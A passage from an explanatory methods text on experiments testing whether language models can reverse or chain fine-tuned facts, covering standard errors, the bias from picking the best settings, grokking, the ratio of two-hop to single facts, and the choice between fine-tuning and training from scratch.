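or about 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. If all 900 answers (30 facts, ten prompts, three seeds) were independent, the standard error would be only 1.7 points. The truth lies somewhere between, depending on how strongly the answers about one fact agree.

The small reported spread suggests that the model's answers about each fact agree strongly across prompts and seeds. If 2.1 points is the spread between single combinations of prompt and seed, each covering 30 facts, independent answers would have produced a spread of about 9 points. The model must then have got nearly the same half of the facts right each time, and the error of 9 points is about right. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't fully explain the calculation.

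A standard error that covers all the sources of variation adds them up separately:

SE² = σ_F²/F + σ_P²/P + σ_S²/S + σ_R²/(F × P × S).

F, P and S are the numbers of facts, prompts and seeds. Each σ measures how much accuracy varies from one fact, prompt or seed to another, and σ_R covers whatever variation remains. Suppose accuracy is 50% and the values are 0.40 for facts, 0.10 for prompts, 0.05 for seeds and 0.28 for the remainder. The standard errors for several designs are:

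| Facts | Prompts | Seeds | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 120 | 10 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 120 | 30 | 10 | 4.4 |

More than tripling the seeds hardly reduces the error, although it requires seven more training runs. Adding 90 invented facts uses much less of the budget and cuts the error by a third. The best use of the budget would differ with other values, so a small pilot to estimate them is worthwhile.

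A bootstrap gives the same kind of estimate without the formula. A program draws 30 facts at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, and resamples the ten prompts and the three seeds in the same way. It averages the answers for that combination, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the standard deviation of the averages. Three seeds are too few for the bootstrap to measure variation between seeds well, so the paper should also report each seed's score.

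Comparing two training methods is easier when both models learn the same facts. The experimenter can then subtract one model's score from the other's on each fact, which cancels much of the variation between easy and hard facts.

The formula gives a standard error of zero when a model reverses none of 30 facts, but the model's true success rate could still be small but nonzero. A model that could reverse 9.5% of facts would fail on all of a random 30 about one time in 20. The larger reversal dataset, with 100 facts in each direction, lowers that 9.5% to about 3%, though Berglund and colleagues trained only one small model on it.

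The same reasoning applies to tasks. The largest GPT-3 model's scores on the seven chatbot tasks ranged from 0% to 100%, so if those tasks are treated as a sample of chatbot tasks in general, their average of about 36% has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The study's error bars show only the variation across three seeds. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with ten other tasks, where accuracy again rose with model size.

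### Choosing among settings

A model that has learned nothing and guesses among 20 names has an expected score of 5% on 30 facts. If the experimenter trains it with 20 different settings and reports the best result, the reported score will average about 13% and will be 17% or more about a quarter of the time, assuming the 20 scores vary independently. In practice they are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

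Choosing the number of epochs by the best score can also inflate results. Wu and colleagues trained for 1, 10, 20 and 30 epochs and reported the highest score. This hardly matters for the gap between 89% and 19% on reworded questions. But their largest improvement on a set of simple inferences, such as whether an invented person weighs over 150 pounds, was from 38% to 45%. With 150 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 4 points, and the best of four independent tries would beat the true score by about 4 points on average. Picking the highest score could therefore account for much of the gain.

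Researchers can also select prompts or training data based on results. In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues wrote most of their prompt formats without looking at the scores, but they say they chose the default format partly because it scored better than the other simple one. For the ten alternative tasks, they chose two extra tasks to have auxiliary demonstrations by checking which ones raised out-of-context accuracy most. Both choices probably raise the reported accuracy, though there's no obvious reason they would cause the improvement with model size.

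The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of invented facts, then train with new seeds on a different set and report only the results on that set. For the couples, this requires a separate list used only for tuning. The prompt format should also be chosen during tuning.

When the claim is that models fail, reporting the best result is fair because picking it biases the evidence against the claim. If the highest reverse accuracy among 20 settings is close to zero, none of the 20 produced a success, even by luck. The settings still have to be good ones, which the experimenter can check without looking at inference scores. A sensible rule is to keep every setting at which the model recalls, say, 90% of the single facts in new wordings, and report the highest two-hop score among those. If no setting passes, the experiment can't yet show whether the model can make the inference.

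Berglund and colleagues chose a batch size of 16 and a learning rate 20% of the one used in pretraining from a sweep on the smallest GPT-3, then used the same settings for the larger models. The sweep cost only about $100, including the queries. But the best learning rate for a model with 350 million weights may not suit one with 175 billion, and one of the three largest models gave much lower probabilities to both correct and random names. The largest GPT-3 recalled 96.7% of names, so the settings worked for at least half of the facts. Recall was 50.0% for the facts taught name first, and a separate sweep on the large model might have improved it.

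For the instruction experiment, the team tried 12 training settings on each size of Llama-1, running each for five epochs. They then trained each model with its best settings for 20 epochs on five seeds. Accuracy on reversed instructions kept fluctuating between 0% and 7% during training. Stopping a run at a peak could have made 7% look like a small success, so the experimenter should choose the stopping point before looking at the reverse score.

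## Should facts be taught by fine-tuning or by training a model from scratch?

Berglund and colleagues tested the reversal curse by fine-tuning existing models because pretraining new ones would have cost too much. Fine-tuning also gives the experimenter a capable model that already understands questions in English. But the model sees the new facts only after pretraining, often in just a few thousand short documents, and it has already been trained on a huge body of text that outsiders usually can't read.

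Experimenters who train a model from scratch write all of its training documents, so they know which facts it read and in which combinations. The model is usually small and trained on an artificial language. Training a model only on invented biographies can show whether a failure occurs without fine-tuning, but not how a commercial model will behave.

### A population of invented people

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained models with at least 124 million weights on everyone's biography, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the other half, so a correct answer had to come from a biography.

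A model trained from scratch on one biography per person learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model trained on one biography per person still failed after reading each one 1,350 times. Models therefore need varied wording even when they learn the facts by training from scratch.

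Accuracy also depended on when the questions were introduced. When the researchers mixed questions and answers into training from the start, accuracy was 86.6% even with one biography per person. They compare this to studying to pass the test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. A pretrained commercial model has also read many questions before an experimenter teaches it a new fact, so fine-tuning it may resemble the mixed run more than the run in which questions came last.

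The city of work is the only attribute that isn't random, because it depends on the employer. When the biographies always named the employer first, fine-tuned models could give the employer and then the city, but did much worse when they had to give the city first. They had apparently linked the city to the company instead of the person. A recall check that included such an attribute would accidentally be a two-hop test. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) avoids this by using biographies in which no fact follows from another.

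### Reversal without fine-tuned facts

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reported the reversal curse independently of Berglund's team and only days later. Allen-Zhu and Li gave models a person's attributes and asked for the name. The training data included such questions, with answers, for half of the people. For the other half, accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy improved only when the biographies in the training data put some attributes before the name.

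These models learned the biographies in pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the sole cause of the original finding. They also saw reversed questions about 50,000 people, while Berglund's models saw only 30 celebrities in both orders, so a shortage of auxiliary demonstrations is an unlikely cause too.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't search their knowledge in reverse at all. This conclusion is broader than their test, which required a model to produce the name itself. Lin's models could often pick the correct name from a list.

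### Inference that appears only after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on an even more artificial language, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each written as a single token. Every entity had 20 random relations to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. The model saw 5% of these facts only on their own. The researchers also combined facts from the other 95% into two-hop facts, and put some of those in the training data.

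After about 14,000 updates, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. With further training, accuracy on new combinations of the 95% rose to almost 100%, but this took about 50 times as many updates as learning the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Given the dataset and batch sizes, the model needed about 23 epochs to learn the training data and more than 1,100 to learn the inference. An experimenter who stopped when training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the model had failed to generalise.

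On questions that combined two facts the model had seen only on their own, accuracy was still zero after two million training updates.

### The ratio of combined to single facts

How soon the inference appeared depended on φ, the number of two-hop facts in training divided by the number of single facts available for making them. Adding entities while keeping φ at 9 made no qualitative difference, but raising φ made the model generalise sooner. At φ = 18 it reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training data. (That is close to the maximum. In this design there are only about 19 possible two-hop facts per single fact, so about 95% of them were in the training data.)

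Wang and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to store. If it memorises everything, it stores A single facts and φA two-hop facts, or

A(1 + φ).

A model that chains facts stores the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of those used as second steps in its upper layers. This requires storing at most 2A facts, whereas memorising requires 8.2A at φ = 7.2. Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores fewer facts. In the experiments, stronger weight decay made the model switch to chaining sooner, as this explanation predicts.

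The same calculation suggests that nothing in the data on invented couples favoured chaining over memorisation. Balesni's team gave two-hop demonstrations for 450 couples, which have 900 single facts between them, so φ was 0.5. A model that memorised the demonstrations would store 900 + 450 = 1,350 facts. A model that chained would store the 900 single facts and a second copy of the 450 birthplaces, which is also 1,350. By this account, adding more couples or training for longer wouldn't have made the data favour chaining.

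An experimenter can raise φ by giving each bridge entity more connections. If K facts lead to Hay (whose wife she is, whose boss, whose neighbour) and M facts lead from her (her birthplace, employer, pet), they make KM two-hop facts from K + M single ones:

φ = KM / (K + M).

φ is the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in the training data. If one first-hop fact and one second-hop fact share a linking entity, they combine into one two-hop fact, so φ is 0.5. With ten of each sharing that entity, there are 100 two-hop facts and 20 single facts, so φ would be 5, or 4 if the experimenter kept 20 of the two-hop facts for testing.

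The φ needed for generalisation is uncertain. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) puts the threshold at about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast, but describes these values as approximate and dependent on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold of about 5.4. Since φ affects the speed of generalisation, these estimates may differ partly because the teams trained for different lengths of time. The values come from models that started with random weights, and a pretrained model may need a lower φ.

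Zhang's team also reports that φ is only about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a public set of multi-step questions. Abramov's team raised it to 6.25 by adding links between facts. The model then learned new combinations of facts, but not of facts it had seen only on their own. A low φ in one question set doesn't mean that φ is low on the web, where people mention a well-known fact in connection with many others.

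Models can make some inferences without storing a second copy of any fact. Wang et al. also trained a model to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, and after long training it succeeded even with values it had seen only as individual facts, never in comparisons. The model can look up both ages in the same layers, while in a two-hop question it has to finish one look-up before starting the other.

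Allen-Zhu and Li got the opposite result with comparisons. They ranked 100 majors and fine-tuned models to say which of two people had the higher-ranked major. After training on 50,000 people, the models were 54% accurate without a chain of thought, compared with about 50% for guessing. These models learned about the people first and the comparison later, while Wang's learned both together and trained for far longer. Wang's attributes also had only 20 possible values. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and no one seems to have varied them one at a time.

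### Four kinds of two-hop question

Wang's team tested composition on questions where both facts had appeared in two-hop training questions and on questions where neither had. The model answered the first kind and failed on the second, but this doesn't show which of the two steps caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added the two mixed cases, where only the first fact or only the second had appeared in those training questions.

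Zhang's experiment on practice as a second step used the same four question types and an artificial language like Wang's. Its training data had 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts made from 38,000 of them, so φ was 7.2. Those 38,000 facts are the practised ones, and the other 2,000 are unpractised. The test had 3,000 questions of each of the first three types and 1,987 of the last.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model | Looped model, English text | What a success shows |
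|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% | 100% | The model chains facts instead of storing each answer |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% | A fact taught only on its own can start a chain |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 97% | 79% | A fact taught only on its own can finish a chain |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 84% | 66% | The model can chain facts it has never used in a chain |

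The looped model runs the same four layers twice, so anything those layers learn from single facts is available for both steps. (An appendix reports 80% and 60% for this model, rather than 97% and 84%, on the two types with an unpractised first fact, perhaps from a shorter run.) The English version used facts from Wikidata, and the researchers had to build it around the 100 best-connected people to get φ up to 7.2. They also limited how often any one answer could occur for the same pair of relations, since a model could otherwise guess "American" whenever it was asked for the nationality of someone's spouse.

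This split lets an experimenter say exactly what a model has learned. Zhang's team could have claimed that the model had learned to combine facts if they had tested only the first type, or that it couldn't if they had tested only the last. The four scores together support the narrower claim that the ordinary model can combine two facts if training has already used the second fact as a second step.

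The split also shows side effects. In one variant, Zhang's team gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, fed in directly as input vectors. Accuracy rose from near zero to almost 100% on questions with a practised first fact and an unpractised second one, but fell from over 80% to about 6% on the reverse combination. Testing only questions with a practised first fact and an unpractised second one would have missed this drop.

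Ye and colleagues tested more directly how much the second step matters. They removed some facts from the second position in every two-hop training question but kept them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions when a model succeeds with an unpractised first fact. In their account, it succeeds because other, practised facts lead to the same bridge entity and have already taught the model a usable representation of that entity.

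Their experiment also supports Biran's finding that a model can represent the bridge entity without using it. Early in training, the researchers could read the right bridge from the model's middle layers 92% of the time for practised facts, even though the model answered hardly any new two-hop questions correctly.

All the test questions in these experiments concern familiar entities. Each entity in Zhang's data has 20 outgoing facts, and the model practises about 19 of them. The invented couples are a harder case because Hay appeared in no two-hop training question. Success with Zhang's looped model therefore wouldn't guarantee success on the couples.

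Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, even for a small model. Zhang's main run took 3.5 million updates and 263 hours on four processors, while Berglund's whole sweep of fine-tuning settings cost about $100.

### Does fine-tuning stand in for pretraining?

Allen-Zhu and Li's results show that fine-tuning and training from scratch lead to the same conclusion about reversal. Berglund's team also cited *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse's group, as evidence that the reversal curse applies to pretraining.

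Grosse's group invented a sentence, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated how much various training texts would raise the probability of the name given the rest of the sentence. Rewordings had a large effect as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the effect was much smaller, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency. The smaller effect therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff", not from learning who was president.

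One translation text that put the English sentences first had an estimated influence of 0.116 on translating English into Mandarin. Putting the Mandarin first reduced this to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

This is limited evidence about pretraining. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change around the model's final weights, and the researchers stress that they don't describe the whole course of training. The sentences about Astrobia were also never in the training data, so estimating their effect on the finished model is closer to simulating a little fine-tuning than to simulating pretraining. The results for real sentences, such as those about George Washington, are more relevant because the model did learn from such text in pretraining.

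Grosse's group suggests that a model handles words it has read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so learning about a name in one role doesn't update how it handles the name in the other. This resembles the explanation for the two-hop failures. Zhang's looped model shares weights between lower and upper layers, so training it on facts in one order and testing it in the other would be a good way to check this idea.

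For two-hop questions, the evidence that the methods differ comes mainly from the semi-synthetic experiment. However, the model's extra practice using the pretrained facts as second steps could also explain that result.

Training two copies of a small model from scratch could distinguish the two explanations. One copy would get a chosen set of facts throughout training, and the other only at the end. Both would get the same documents the same number of times, and neither would get two-hop questions that use the chosen facts. If the copies scored alike on all four types of question, teaching the facts late would not be the problem. Berglund's and Balesni's teams can't run this comparison on a commercial model because they don't control its pretraining.

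### Designs in between

Some experimenters pretrain a small model themselves and then fine-tune it. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, taught a two-layer model eight attributes of each of 256 artificial subjects. They then tested it on lists of pairs in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon", where the right continuation is "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that the list is about countries, and then recall the country of the last item.

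After pretraining, the model recalled facts in the format it knew but scored almost zero on the lists. Fine-tuning it on lists about half of the subjects fixed this for the other half too. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning taught the model a new way to reach stored facts, not new facts, because it had learned every subject's attributes in pretraining. They also recorded whether wrong answers had the right type or belonged to the right subject, which helps show which part of the task failed. The examples are in the prompt, so the task is only partly out-of-context reasoning, but the same two-phase design would work for two-hop questions.

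With larger models, experimenters can make fine-tuning more like pretraining. Kirchenbauer's team mixed invented documents with web text, and Slocum's team used 40,000 documents per false claim, an approach called synthetic document finetuning. Slocum's team also tested how deeply the model held each claim by asking related questions, challenging its answers and checking whether its hidden states represented the claim like genuine knowledge. Many claims passed, but those that contradicted basic world knowledge were often easy to dislodge.

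These documents resemble pretraining text in their variety, but they repeat a claim much more often than pretraining text repeats an ordinary fact. In one count of The Pile, the median real name occurred at most about 2,000 times, far fewer than 40,000. An implanted claim may therefore be more prominent than an ordinary fact, and success with it may overstate what a model can do with facts that appear only occasionally in its training data.

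### Which design suits which question?

| Question | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can this kind of model learn the inference at all, and from what data? | Training from scratch, with all four types of two-hop question | Small model, artificial language |
| Does a failure come from teaching facts late? | Two small models, with the same facts taught early or late | Result may not hold at larger sizes |
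| Can a particular capable model draw conclusions from new facts? | Fine-tuning on invented facts, with recall checks | A failure may come from the artificial data |
| Can it combine new facts with what it already knows? | Fine-tuning on invented facts about real things | Unknown earlier practice with the real facts |
| What follows from a claim that is widespread in its training text? | Synthetic documents mixed with ordinary text | High dose, and documents may state the conclusion |

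The first and third designs are most useful together. If a fine-tuned model fails on two invented facts, the experimenter can train a small model from scratch on a set of facts with the same connections and the same φ. If the small model also fails, even after very long training, the structure of the data is probably the cause, and the experimenter should add connections before testing the larger model again. If the small model succeeds, the inference can be learned from the data, and the larger model more likely failed because the facts were taught late, because of the training settings, or because of something it learned earlier.
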